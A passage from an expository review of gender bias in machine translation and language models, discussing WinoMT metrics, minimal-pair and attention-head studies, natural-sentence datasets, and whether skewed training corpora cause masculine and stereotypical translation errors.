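| System | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Makes everyone masculine | 50% | 67 | 0 |
| Always follows the stereotype | 50% | 0 | 100 |

All three have the same accuracy, but ΔG picks out the masculine default and ΔS picks out the stereotyping. The 2019 results contain both. Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial services and two academic models. These are some of the results for two of the services:

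| Target language | Google: accuracy | ΔG | ΔS | Microsoft: accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 53.1% | 23.4 | 21.3 | 47.3% | 36.8 | 23.2 |
| French | 63.6% | 6.4 | 26.7 | 44.7% | 36.4 | 29.7 |
| Italian | 39.6% | 32.9 | 21.5 | 39.8% | 39.8 | 17.0 |
| Hebrew | 53.7% | 7.9 | 37.8 | 48.1% | 14.9 | 32.9 |
| Arabic | 48.5% | 43.7 | 16.1 | 47.3% | 48.3 | 13.4 |
| German | 59.4% | 12.5 | 12.5 | 74.1% | 0.0 | 30.2 |

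Microsoft's German translations were the most accurate in the study and did equally well for men and women on average, but they depended heavily on the stereotype. Both services mostly showed a masculine default when translating into Arabic. ΔS was above zero for every system and language.

A system can translate the pronoun correctly and still get the noun wrong. Google's Spanish translation of "The janitor does not like the baker because she always messes up the kitchen" used "ella" for "she" but the masculine "el panadero" for the baker. When the researchers changed "the baker" to "the pretty baker", the translation became "la panadera bonita". Adding "pretty" to the nouns for women and "handsome" to the nouns for men throughout the test raised Google's Spanish accuracy from 53.1% to 63.5%. In the prior-and-cue model, the adjective is another cue.

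### Minimal Pair Accuracy and Prior Bias

A system that always translates "librarian" into Italian as the feminine "la bibliotecaria" is right whenever the pronoun is "she". In a balanced test it scores 50% on librarians without ever using the pronoun. Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, therefore grouped WinoMT sentences into minimal pairs, which differ only in the pronoun:

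- The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books.
- The analyst consulted with the librarian because he knows a lot about books.

Minimal Pair Accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which both translations have the right gender. A system that always writes "la bibliotecaria" scores 0, because it gets only one sentence of each pair right.

Each pair has one pro-stereotypical and one anti-stereotypical sentence, so the ordinary accuracies also reveal how often a system gets exactly one of the two right:

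exactly one right = pro-stereotypical accuracy + anti-stereotypical accuracy − 2 × Minimal Pair Accuracy

A high value usually means that the system kept the same gender when the pronoun changed.

In March 2026, Manna and colleagues added a second measure, Prior Bias, based on their sentences with "they", such as "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair". It is the split between masculine and feminine forms in the translations, excluding those in which the software finds no gender. The two measures help distinguish a strong expectation about gender from a failure to use the pronoun.

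### From Llama 2 to TowerInstruct

The March 2026 study applied these measures to three related models translating from English into Italian. Llama 2 is a general language model, TowerBase is Llama 2 trained further on ordinary and parallel text, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase instruction-tuned on examples of translation tasks. The researchers compared them with three dedicated translation systems from the 2025 study, OPUS-MT, NLLB-200 and mBART, for which they report no Prior Bias.

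| | Overall accuracy | Men | Women | Pro-stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | Minimal Pair Accuracy | Masculine share without a cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 48.9% | 80.8% | 23.3% | 64.8% | 40.1% | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 47.4% | 78.4% | 22.6% | 65.2% | 36.6% | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6% | 72.9% | 52.0% | 75.9% | 49.7% | 36.7% | 75.2% |
| OPUS-MT | 42.6% | 70.1% | 20.6% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 6.1% | – |
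| NLLB-200 | 57.0% | 79.6% | 41.8% | 74.9% | 47.3% | 30.2% | – |
| mBART | 60.9% | 83.2% | 46.5% | 76.6% | 54.0% | 38.5% | – |

The overall figures are consistent with the separate figures for men and women only if all 240 sentences with a neutral pronoun count as errors. A system that got the gender of every man and woman right would therefore score only 94% overall.

Llama 2 was right about nearly half the sentences but only 13.1% of the pairs. By the formula above, it got exactly one sentence right in 79% of pairs. For TowerInstruct that figure fell to 52%, so it adapted to the pronoun far more often. The biggest change was for women in mostly male jobs, where accuracy rose from 9.9% to 40.9%.

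The jobs in the correct pairs also changed. With Llama 2, 73% of the correct pairs involved a job associated with women, while with TowerInstruct the split was almost even. Neither Llama 2 nor TowerBase ever produced "la meccanica" for a female mechanic.

Part of the improvement came with lower accuracy for men, which fell by 7.9 percentage points between Llama 2 and TowerInstruct. Some of this fall may be a measurement problem, because translations without a detectable gender count as errors, and their share rose from 9.4% to 12.8%. If those extra cases were spread evenly between men and women, they would explain less than half the fall. The rest is consistent with TowerInstruct defaulting to masculine forms less often than Llama 2, whose default happened to be correct for many men.

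Unlike the dedicated systems, the other three models have no encoder, so they process the English sentence and the Italian translation as one continuous text. This newer design was not generally better on this test. mBART had slightly higher Minimal Pair Accuracy than TowerInstruct, and NLLB-200, with 600 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), beat Llama 2, which has 7 billion.

Further training on translations had little effect by itself, since TowerBase did no better than Llama 2. The improvement came with instruction tuning, but Manna and colleagues could not tell which part of that training was responsible.

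### What attention can and cannot show

Manna and colleagues also examined the models' attention heads. For each word a model produces, an attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the preceding text and passes on more information from words with more weight. They measured how much weight fell on "she" when a model produced the Italian noun for the person "she" referred to.

Two heads in the same layer gave "she" notably high weights: 0.11 and 0.12 in Llama 2, 0.17 and 0.16 in TowerBase, and 0.19 and 0.16 in TowerInstruct. When the models translated the word for the other person in the sentence, the same heads gave the pronoun a weight of at most 0.04, so they were not simply responding to any pronoun.

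Most of the increase came between Llama 2 and TowerBase, although TowerBase translated gender no better. The researchers suggest that TowerBase had learned to find the cue but did not yet use it in its output. The evidence for this is weak, because a high weight doesn't prove that the information affected the translation. The analysis also covered only pairs that the models translated correctly. In the older models, most of these pairs involved jobs associated with women, so strong attention to "she" may partly reflect nouns and pronouns that often occur together.

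A stronger test is to switch attention heads off and see whether the translation changes. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues ran this test in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (November 2026). They ranked each model's heads by the weight given to the pronoun, then set the output of the top ones to zero. The table shows how often this changed the more probable Italian article from the correct gender to the wrong one.

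| | Heads switched off | Feminine changed to masculine | Masculine changed to feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | 4 of 1,024 | 74.3% | 9.5% |
| GemmaX2 | 12 of 672 | 49.6% | 8.2% |
| TowerPlus | 7 of 672 | 27.2% | 0.6% |

Switching off up to 20 random heads had almost no effect, so these particular heads help produce feminine forms. Most masculine forms did not change when these heads were switched off, as you would expect if the model defaults to the masculine when it loses the gender cue.

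The noun also mattered in some models. In GemmaX2, translations became masculine in 70% of cases for women in jobs associated with men, compared with 31% for women in jobs associated with women. Without the pronoun, the model used the gender usually associated with the job. TowerPlus showed almost no such difference, perhaps because it also carries gender information by routes that the experiment did not capture.

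### Better use of the cue, same masculine default

GemmaX2 and TowerPlus are newer translation models based on Gemma 2, a general model with 9 billion parameters. The November study tested them in four languages.

| | Minimal Pair Accuracy: Italian | Spanish | French | German | Masculine share without a cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 10.2% | 20.4% | 10.4% | 23.9% | 84–87% |
| GemmaX2 | 43.2% | 72.2% | 55.8% | 68.1% | 69–78% |
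| TowerPlus | 64.3% | 87.0% | 70.5% | 79.9% | 89–93% |

In the March study, Minimal Pair Accuracy rose as the masculine default weakened. TowerPlus was an exception, using the pronoun best of all the models but also having the strongest masculine default. When the pronoun was "they", it translated 93% of people as masculine. Testing it only on Spanish sentences with "he" and "she" might make this bias seem nearly gone. In terms of the prior-and-cue model, TowerPlus's training strengthened the cue without weakening the prior.

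All these models are small by current standards, and nobody appears to have published Minimal Pair Accuracy for the largest models. Murillo and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, but their Basque version of WinoMT removes the gender cue. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) included a spoken version of WinoMT in a comparison of 22 speech translation systems, but covered only models below 32 billion parameters so that others could repeat the work more easily.

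The evidence for ChatGPT is limited to single examples, which can't provide an error rate. In March 2025, September 2025 and July 2026, it mistranslated a male housekeeper as the feminine "la governante". This case is hard because the masculine "il governante" usually means a ruler, so a good translation would need a different noun.

### Can software identify the gender?

WinoMT depends on software to identify the gender in each translation. To check the software, Stanovsky and colleagues had native speakers label 100 translations for each combination of system and language. The software agreed with the speakers 87% of the time on average, close to the 90% agreement between speakers.

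Some of the remaining errors come from the target languages. The masculine and feminine forms of "baker" look the same in ordinary Hebrew spelling, and French and Italian shorten the article to "l'" before a vowel for both genders. Other nouns have only one form, and Stanovsky and colleagues give Spanish "sastre" (tailor) and French "soldat" (soldier) as examples. If a language has no feminine form for a job, a system can lose points on every sentence about a woman who does it, which raises ΔG even though the system is not at fault.

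Undetected genders also limit Minimal Pair Accuracy, because a pair fails if the gender in either translation is undetected. If 12.8% of translations are undetected, as with TowerInstruct, this could cause from 12.8% of pairs to fail (if undetected translations always come two to a pair) up to 25.6% (if they never do). A model that always used the pronoun correctly would then score only about 74% to 87%.

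Human judgement avoids some of these problems. Staliūnaitė and colleagues hired professional translators to translate 100 WinoMT sentences and to mark whether the gender in translations was correct. Rescigno and colleagues went further. They wrote annotation guidelines called ConGA, and a trained linguist applied them to every mention of a person in a set of English sentences from talks and in two Italian translations of each sentence.

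In the English text, the linguist marked each mention of a person as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, based on context. In the Italian, the linguist marked only words whose form shows gender, and used numbers to link each person's mentions across the two languages. The guidelines separate errors, where the Italian contradicts the English, from bias, where the Italian adds a gender that the English leaves open.

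| English source | Italian form | TowerInstruct | mBART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine | Feminine | 104 | 88 |
| Feminine | Masculine | 8 | 25 |
| Masculine | Masculine | 173 | 165 |
| Masculine | Feminine | 0 | 2 |
| Ambiguous | Masculine | 215 | 221 |
| Ambiguous | Feminine | 35 | 29 |

When the English source stated that someone was a woman and the Italian translation showed a gender, TowerInstruct got the gender right 93% of the time (104 of 112) and mBART 78%. The paper's recall figures are much lower, at 35% and 30%, because the denominator is every feminine mention in the English, including pronouns that Italian normally omits.

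TowerInstruct's 93% is also far above its 52% for women on WinoMT. The tests differ in several ways, but a likely reason is that the pronoun contradicts the stereotype in half of WinoMT's sentences, by design, and less often in ordinary speech. Errors in ConGA can be subtle. In a sentence about women who had to leave work once they got married because "the husbands wouldn't let them work", both systems used the feminine "sposate" for "married" but the masculine "li" for "them".

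### Removing the ambiguity

When a system translates "the doctor" in a WinoMT sentence as the masculine "el doctor", the error may come from linking "her" to the nurse rather than from associating doctors with men. *Investigating Failures of Automatic Translation in the Case of Unambiguous Gender* (Renduchintala and Williams, 2022) ruled out this explanation by using sentences such as "My nurse is a good father", whose grammar allows only one reading. The study generated 1.8 million sentences and tested translation into 20 languages.

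Systems still made many gender errors. The best one overall, a 1.2-billion-parameter version of M2M-100, produced the right gender in 74% of sentences in Portuguese, 73% in German, 53% in Italian and 44% in Urdu. The Italian figure exaggerates the failure, because only 25% of the sentences had the wrong gender. The other 22% were inconclusive, mostly due to other translation errors.

Accuracy usually fell when the stated gender contradicted the stereotype. In German, it was 13 percentage points lower for men in jobs associated with women than for men in jobs associated with men. The corresponding drop for women was 31 points. With this system, the drop was larger for women in all 20 languages, although the differences were tiny in Hindi and Urdu.

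Word order made little difference. The system did about as well with "That engineer is my sister" as with "He works as an engineer", even though in the second it could have translated the pronoun before reaching the noun. It did slightly better when gendered words appeared on both sides of the noun, which fits the idea that two cues are stronger than one.

Renduchintala and Williams also invented job titles, such as "plumbervist" and "farper", that don't appear in any corpus. Accuracy was still higher for men, so part of the error must come from a masculine default that doesn't depend on the noun. But "nurson" had the highest accuracy of the invented titles in sentences about women and the lowest in sentences about men. Since systems split unfamiliar words into fragments, part of its association with women may come from "nurse".

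### Natural sentences

Another objection to these tests is that their sentences are artificial. A system may do badly on them because they look unlike its training text, and developers could raise its score by training it on similar patterns. *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation* (Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky, 2021) addresses this with BUG, a collection of 108,419 sentences from Wikipedia and medical research papers. The researchers found the sentences by searching for 14 grammatical patterns that normally link a job to a pronoun, such as an officer "who distinguished himself".

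Three systems translated BUG into eight languages. ΔG and ΔS were above zero in all 24 combinations of system and language, with ΔS between 12 and 24, so the errors on WinoMT are not just a product of its artificial sentences. The bias towards stereotypes was stronger in sentences with more pronouns, which Levy and colleagues attribute to those sentences being more complex.

Average accuracy was about 70%, compared with 48% in the earlier work on artificial sentences. This doesn't mean that the systems were better at using pronouns, because a system that ignores them makes fewer errors on BUG. BUG has three times as many masculine pronouns as feminine ones and about twice as many stereotypical sentences as anti-stereotypical ones. A system that translated everyone as masculine would score 76%.

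Natural sentences are also harder to label. People checked a sample of 1,700 and found that BUG had the right gender in 85% of cases. In "A physician who respects her autonomy should respect Ann's right to make this decision", "her" refers to Ann, but BUG labels the physician as female. A translation with a male physician then counts as an error on an anti-stereotypical sentence, although it doesn't contradict the English. Mistakes like this may inflate the measured bias somewhat.

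### Whether wider context helps

In real documents, the gender cue is often in another sentence. In *Does Context Help Mitigate Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation?*, Gete and Etchegoyhen (2024) compared systems that translate one sentence at a time with systems that also receive the previous sentence. They gave each system a correct translation and one with the wrong gender, and checked which it assigned the higher probability.

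| | German: without context | German: with context | French: without context | French: with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, jobs associated with women | 17% | 56% | 21% | 49% |
| Women, jobs associated with men | 18% | 40% | 9% | 31% |
| Men, jobs associated with women | 89% | 89% | 87% | 97% |
| Men, jobs associated with men | 97% | 93% | 97% | 97% |

Context improved translations most for women, but the improvement was larger in jobs associated with women than in other jobs. In German, the gap between these two groups of jobs grew from almost nothing to 16 percentage points. Gete and Etchegoyhen conclude that context can maintain or increase bias.

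The prior-and-cue model suggests a milder reading, in which the differences between job nouns may have existed even without context, but the masculine default was strong enough to hide most of them. When the system had a cue, the cue overcame the weaker priors but not the stronger ones.

Context can also do harm when it contains no information about gender. Gete and Etchegoyhen tested Basque-to-Spanish translation on parliamentary sentences in which neither the source sentence nor the one before it determines the gender. Adding the previous sentence reduced accuracy for feminine forms from 10% to 2% and raised it for masculine forms from 90% to 98%. When they replaced the previous sentence with one from a TED talk, accuracy was 12% for feminine forms and 88% for masculine forms. The parliamentary context probably strengthened the bias toward masculine forms just by revealing the topic.

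## Does the training corpus cause the errors?

The claim that noun and pronoun co-occurrence in training text produces gender bias depends on four premises:

1. The training corpus is skewed, so some nouns occur mostly with masculine words and others mostly with feminine ones.
2. A system trained on the corpus learns this skew.
3. When the system chooses a gender, its choices follow the skew noun by noun.
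4. No other factor explains those choices as well.

There is strong evidence that corpora are skewed and fairly strong evidence that language models learn from the skew. The evidence that translations follow the skew noun by noun is much weaker, and several other factors affect the size of the bias.

A translation system learns about nurses and mechanics only through its training. The actual gender balance of a profession is therefore not a separate cause of the errors, because it can affect translations only by influencing what people write or which answers they reward.

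### How skewed the training text is

Thaler and colleagues could examine a model's training text directly because the Allen Institute for AI published both its language model OLMo and Dolma, the collection of about three trillion words and word fragments used to train OLMo. They retrieved 100,000 documents from Dolma for each of 220 occupations and counted how often masculine words (such as "he", "father" and "husband") and feminine words appeared in the same sentence as the occupation.

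Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with feminine words than masculine ones. "Homemaker" had the highest feminine share, at 84.8%. On average, occupations were 25 percentage points from an even split, equivalent to 75% versus 25%. Construction jobs were 37 points away and healthcare support jobs 1 point.

These figures show each occupation's total leaning. If masculine words are more common in Dolma overall, as they are in most of the English corpora described earlier, then more than 28 occupations have a noun-specific skew towards women.

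In *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization* (2023), Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues counted noun forms instead of pronouns in translation data. They used OPUS-100, a sample of the collection used to train the OPUS-MT translation systems, with about a million sentences for each language. In the German text, the feminine forms of the job titles they studied appeared 1,351 times, and the masculine forms were almost ten times as common, a form imbalance of 3.3 bits. Forms with an inclusive ending, such as "Mechaniker*in", appeared seven times. As in Spanish, some masculine forms may refer to people in general, so the text didn't necessarily mention ten times as many men as women.

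### What OLMo learned from Dolma

To test whether OLMo had learned the skew, Thaler and colleagues had it continue openings such as "On a typical day, the nurse". They used 23 prompts for each occupation, some of them flattering or critical, and four sampling settings. They generated 50 responses per combination, or about a million texts for each version of the model, and kept only those whose gendered words all had the same gender.

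The base model, trained only on Dolma, without instruction tuning, reflected the corpus fairly closely. Across occupations, women's share in its output correlated significantly with their share in Dolma, regardless of the prompts and sampling settings. But its output was more skewed than the corpus. The average occupation was 35 percentage points from an even split, compared with 25 in Dolma. Women's share was 15.7 points lower than in Dolma for farming, fishing and forestry, and 2.7 points higher for cleaning jobs.

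Some of this amplification may come from how the researchers counted. A sentence in Dolma about "the farmer and his wife" adds one masculine and one feminine word to the count for "farmer", so the sentence looks balanced. If OLMo wrote the same sentence, the researchers would discard the text because it contains words of both genders. The output could therefore look more skewed than the corpus even if OLMo had copied the corpus exactly.

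The correlation is less vulnerable to this problem, and it compares individual occupations, as the causal argument requires. But OLMo was writing English prose rather than translating a source sentence, and it was not trained on parallel text.

### Frequent forms and accurate translations

Eluz and colleagues looked for a similar connection in translation. They tested the systems OPUS-MT and mBART50 on WinoMT sentences. Native speakers of German, Spanish and Hebrew supplied masculine and feminine forms for 40 job titles, which gave 45 to 67 pairs per language because some titles have more than one translation. The researchers calculated an F1 score for each form and compared OPUS-MT's scores with how often each form appears in OPUS-100.

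More frequent forms had higher scores in all three languages. Translation systems also split rarer words into fragments, so feminine forms usually consist of more fragments than masculine ones. This is another possible cause of the bias, since a system might prefer "Arzt" to "Ärztin" because the shorter form is easier to produce. Forms with more fragments tended to have lower scores, but the correlation was significant only in German.

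After accounting for frequency, the researchers found no significant effect of splitting (p = 0.78 for German, 0.62 for Spanish and 0.39 for Hebrew). P-values this high are compatible with splitting having no effect of its own, but they don't prove it, since a small effect could go unnoticed with so few nouns. Even if splitting did matter, the corpus would still be partly responsible, because the software that splits words learns which ones to keep whole from their frequency in text.

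If a system's vocabulary is public, outsiders can check which forms it stores whole to estimate form imbalance in a corpus they can't read. mBART50 kept almost none of the feminine forms whole in any of the three languages.

### A masculine default could produce the same correlation

The correlation between frequency and accuracy may have a simpler explanation. Eluz and colleagues analysed masculine and feminine forms together, and the masculine forms were both more frequent and more accurately translated. A system biased towards the masculine for every noun, without learning anything about particular nouns, would produce the same correlation.

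Comparing the two forms of each noun avoids this problem. If the imbalance of each noun matters, nouns whose feminine form is much rarer than their masculine form should have a larger gap in accuracy. The researchers made a related comparison using the number of fragments, which roughly indicates how rare a form is. The correlations were in the expected direction but weak (−0.25 in German, −0.21 in Spanish and −0.11 in Hebrew), and none was statistically significant.

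Comparing pro-stereotypical forms with anti-stereotypical ones gave stronger correlations, from −0.37 to −0.41. But a system that defaults to masculine forms could produce these correlations too. The pro-stereotypical form tends to be shorter and more accurate for a mechanic, where it is masculine, but longer and less accurate for a housekeeper, where it is feminine. Combining the two kinds of jobs creates a correlation between length and accuracy even if the system treats every noun alike.

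A masculine default may come from the corpus. Murillo and colleagues found one in translations from Basque. They attribute it to masculine forms being more frequent in training data and grammatically unmarked, meaning that speakers also use them for people in general. These causes are hard to separate, because using the masculine for people in general makes masculine forms more frequent.

Systems treat some nouns differently from others. In Manna and colleagues' results for English to Italian, OPUS-MT gave the right gender for 34% of women in jobs associated with women, but 9% of women in jobs associated with men. If it had only a masculine default, the two figures should be about the same. It must have learned something about particular jobs, but these results don't show whether corpus counts would predict which jobs.

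### Choosing the rarer form

Conti and colleagues directly compared each word's frequency with a system's choices. Their speech translation systems were trained only on the public dataset MuST-C, so the researchers could count the masculine and feminine forms of words referring to the speaker throughout the training text.

As noted earlier, 87.8% of the main system's feminine choices in Spanish were the rarer form of the word. The share was similar in French (85.5%) and Italian (92.1%). Less than 10% of its masculine choices were the rarer form. The researchers took this as evidence of a general masculine preference, but that evidence is weaker because the speaker's voice could lead the system to choose the feminine form, however rare it was.

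The test also contained few words that could distinguish the two explanations. If the masculine form of a word is more common, a general masculine default and a preference based on that word's frequency both favour the masculine. They make different predictions only for words whose feminine form is more common, which made up about 10% of the Spanish cases. Rearranging the published counts shows how often the system chose the feminine in each group:

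| Target language | Feminine form more common in training | Masculine form more common in training |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 24 of 46 (52%) | 173 of 394 (44%) |
| French | 22 of 38 (58%) | 130 of 317 (41%) |
| Italian | 12 of 25 (48%) | 140 of 332 (42%) |

In all three languages, the system chose the feminine somewhat more often when the feminine form was more common. Noun-specific learning would produce this pattern, but both the differences and the groups are small. Women may also have spoken a larger share of the sentences in the left-hand column.

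The test with the audio removed better shows which gender the system favours by default. Without audio, the system's predictions were more masculine on average than the training data, but they differed between words. The masculine share was 85% to 88% for words that the full system translated as masculine, and 58% to 71% for words it translated as feminine.

A uniform default would give the same share in both groups, so the system's predictions did vary from case to case. But the variation need not come from the words themselves, because the system could still use the part of the translation it had already produced, and an earlier feminine adjective would make another feminine form more likely. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare each word's frequency in the corpus with the probability the system gives it without audio, in sentences where no earlier word shows the gender.

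### Fine-tuning on balanced sentences

Correlations can't establish a cause, so Eluz and colleagues also changed the data. They fine-tuned OPUS-MT for about ten minutes on correctly translated sentences of the form "She is the doctor" and "He is the doctor", with equal numbers for each gender. They adjusted only the embedding layer, the part of the model that stores a list of numbers for each word or word fragment.

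Accuracy improved, while overall translation quality stayed about the same. ΔG, the gap in scores between men and women, shrank, but ΔS, the gap between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, grew in German and Spanish and fell only slightly in Hebrew.

Another version of the experiment also added every job title to the system's vocabulary, so the system no longer split any of them. The table shows the results with both changes.

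| Target language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ΔG before | ΔG after | ΔS before | ΔS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 62.2% | 67.8% | 9.6 | 1.1 | 12.5 | 21.7 |
| Spanish | 56.3% | 58.0% | 16.4 | 14.0 | 16.7 | 18.2 |
| Hebrew | 52.1% | 52.4% | 12.3 | 10.4 | 40.4 | 40.7 |

Adding the job titles helped little more than fine-tuning alone and lowered translation quality, which is further evidence that splitting is not the main problem. In German, the scores for men and women ended up nearly equal, but the system relied more on stereotypes than before. The masculine default may have hidden part of the stereotyping, as it seems to have done in Gete and Etchegoyhen's experiments with wider context.

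The experiment shows that a small amount of new data can change the bias, but not that the imbalance in the original corpus caused the bias. The new sentences made the two genders equally frequent, but they also gave the system many clear examples in which "she" goes with a feminine noun, so the improvement could come from the system's better use of the pronoun. The job titles in the fine-tuning sentences also came from the test set, so the results may not extend to other nouns.

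### Different systems trained on the same data

If the corpus alone determined the bias, systems trained on the same text should be about equally biased. In *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Costa-jussà, Escolano and colleagues (2020) tested this with two multilingual designs, one that shares an encoder and decoder across all languages and one that has a separate encoder and decoder for each language. They trained both on the same proceedings of the European Parliament, with about two million sentence pairs per language pair, plus a million English–Russian pairs from another source.

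| English to | Shared: accuracy | ΔG | ΔS | Separate: accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 51.7% | 28.5 | 6.8 | 65.5% | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Spanish | 44.8% | 43.4 | 6.8 | 57.9% | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| French | 43.7% | 36.9 | 2.3 | 49.1% | 21.5 | 11.4 |

In Spanish, the gap between men and women was three times as large with the shared design. Its lower ΔS doesn't make it fairer, because a system that translates almost everyone as masculine can't vary gender much by stereotype.

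The researchers also trained both designs without the Russian data. Adding Russian raised the Spanish ΔG from 24.8 to 43.4 in the shared design and lowered it from 20.7 to 14.6 in the separate design, although the English–Spanish sentences stayed the same. The bias in a system's Spanish translations therefore depends on more than the Spanish text.

The two designs seem to differ in how well they use gender cues. Classifiers trained to identify a person's gender from the encoder's output did better with the separate encoders. The separate design also tended to spread its attention more evenly over the source sentence, which may help it use a pronoun that is far from the noun.

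These results don't rule out the corpus as a cause. ΔG and ΔS were above zero for every system in the study, so the design changed the size of the bias but never reversed it. The systems could learn masculine and stereotypical associations from the corpus, while their design affects how often a gender cue overrides them.

### When the system overlooks the pronoun

*A Tale of Pronouns* (Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2023) studied how two general language models, Flan-T5 and mT0, use gender cues. Both had been instruction-tuned on many tasks, including translation. The table shows how often each model gave the right gender in WinoMT sentences.

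| Model and target language | Women, jobs associated with women | Women, jobs associated with men | Men, jobs associated with women | Men, jobs associated with men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, Spanish | 76% | 39% | 80% | 95% |
| Flan-T5, German | 65% | 68% | 77% | 80% |
| mT0, Spanish | 37% | 12% | 86% | 94% |
| mT0, German | 39% | 22% | 86% | 92% |

mT0 made most women masculine even in jobs associated with women, so its masculine default often outweighed both the stereotype and the pronoun. Flan-T5 depended heavily on the stereotype in Spanish but hardly at all in German. The same model can therefore follow noun associations in one language and not in another.

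The researchers used a method called integrated gradients to estimate how much each English word contributed to the choice of job title in each translation. They report that the pronoun contributed about 14% less when the models wrongly gave a woman a masculine job title than when they correctly gave her a feminine one. They found no such pattern for men.

This result is uncertain because the paper's text and the caption of the table containing the 14% figure define the sign in opposite ways. Under the caption's definition, the pronoun contributed more to the wrong translations. The text's definition is more plausible, because the researchers later improved Flan-T5's translations with examples chosen for their low pronoun contribution. The estimates also cover only translations in which the researchers could find one of the expected job titles, which were 64% of Flan-T5's Spanish translations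 and 39% of its German ones.

In German, the pronoun contributed least for men in jobs associated with men, where both models were most accurate. This is consistent with the models using masculine forms by default, which gives the correct answer here even without "he".

Conti and colleagues found a similar difference with speech, where feminine forms depended more on the recording than masculine ones did. They hid the parts of each recording that had most influenced the choice of gender, up to 20% of the total. In Spanish, this reversed 61% of the main system's feminine choices but only 19% of its masculine ones. The most influential word was often "I", which has no gender in writing but carries the speaker's voice in a recording.

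Overlooking the pronoun is therefore a second cause of errors in sentences that state a gender. It can't be the only cause, because a system that ignored the pronoun and had no bias toward either gender would choose the masculine and feminine equally often. Something else must make the masculine more likely, and the skewed corpus is the obvious candidate. The corpus may also help explain why the pronoun has only a weak influence on the translation. Wisniewski and colleagues suggested that a system that can already predict most pronouns gains little from learning to use the source.

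### Training after the main corpus

In Thaler and colleagues' study, further training after the main corpus reversed OLMo's overall bias. A version fine-tuned on instructions and answers represented women more evenly than the base model did. A third version, also trained on people's or models' preferences between answers, overrepresented women in most occupations.

The fine-tuning data can't fully explain this, since 61% of its gendered associations with occupations were still masculine. The preference data consisted of pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Both kinds leaned towards men, with an average imbalance of 20.4% in the rejected answers and 12.8% in the accepted ones. Training makes a model less likely to produce answers like the rejected ones, so Thaler and colleagues suggest that it could have pushed OLMo towards women even though the data mentioned men more often. If they are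 right, a prediction based on word counts in the preference data would get the direction of the shift wrong.

Gadhia and colleagues followed a newer model, OLMo 3, through three stages of later training. They asked each version for short life stories about people in 15 occupations, without specifying a gender, then used a second model to identify the main character's gender. The second model was right 90.5% of the time on stories for which the researchers had specified the gender.

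| Version of OLMo 3 | Odds of a female character, relative to the base model | Women's share if the base model's share were 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 50% |
| After fine-tuning on instructions | 2.31 | 70% |
| After training on preferences | 2.77 | 73% |
| After training on tasks with checkable answers | 3.14 | 76% |

Gadhia and colleagues conclude that the 7.7% surplus of feminine words in the fine-tuning data is far too small to explain the change, especially since most people in the 15 occupations in that data were men.

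The comparison isn't decisive, because the odds ratios describe a change from the base model. If the original training text had been strongly masculine, fine-tuning on nearly balanced text could increase the share of women considerably. We can't check this from the results, because the researchers counted words only in the fine-tuning data. They also didn't examine the preference data, which may have contributed to the later increases. The mostly male occupations in the fine-tuning data are stronger evidence against a simple effect of word counts.

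Differences between occupations remained much larger than the effect of later training. Compared with an artist, the odds of a female character were 8.21 times as high for a secretary and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter. That is more than a thousandfold difference between secretary and carpenter, while all the later training together raised the odds by a factor of about three. Later training acted mainly like a change in a corpus's volume skew, raising women's share across occupations but leaving the stereotypes in place.

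This pattern partly results from the statistical model, which estimates a single effect of training for all occupations. But the researchers also compared occupations individually, and carpenters and mechanics remained mostly men at every stage.

Later training can also affect translation. Manna and colleagues found that instruction tuning weakened the masculine default in Italian translations. They didn't count the gendered words in the tuning data, so their results don't show whether word counts could explain the change.

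### Bias in sentences without gendered associations

If co-occurrence causes the bias, a model should have no preference between "he" and "she" when none of the other words in a sentence is tied to either gender. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) tested this on 28 general language models in *Are Models Biased on Text Without Gender-Related Language?*. They measured how gendered each word was by comparing its PMI with "she" to its PMI with "he" in the Pile, a large public training corpus. They then compared sentences that had no strongly gendered words apart from the pronoun, such as "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here". For this pair, 22 of the 28 models clearly favoured the version with "he".

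The researchers counted a model as fair on a pair if it gave neither version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other. Models were fair on only 9% to 41% of pairs. Removing more of the gender-associated words made little difference. In a set of 4,404 short sentence pairs, it changed the proportion of fair results by at most 1.3 percentage points.

This seems to contradict the corpus explanation, but the test doesn't account for volume skew, because the difference between the two PMI scores leaves it out. If "he" is twice as common as "she" in a corpus, a model that reproduced this ratio exactly would make the version with "he" about twice as probable, and the model would be classified as biased.

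Small associations can also add up. The researchers considered only the most strongly gendered word in each sentence, so a sentence could pass even if several of its words were slightly associated with men. Combinations of words may have associations that the individual words lack.

Volume skew can't explain every result, because several models preferred "she" in the short sentences. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which a model clearly favoured "she" minus the percentage in which it clearly favoured "he", after removing gender-associated words.

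| Model | Short sentences | WinoBias sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | +21 | −55 |
| GPT-J 6B | +13 | −45 |
| OLMo 7B | +48 | −72 |
| OPT 6.7B | −51 | −62 |
| Llama 2 70B | −27 | −65 |

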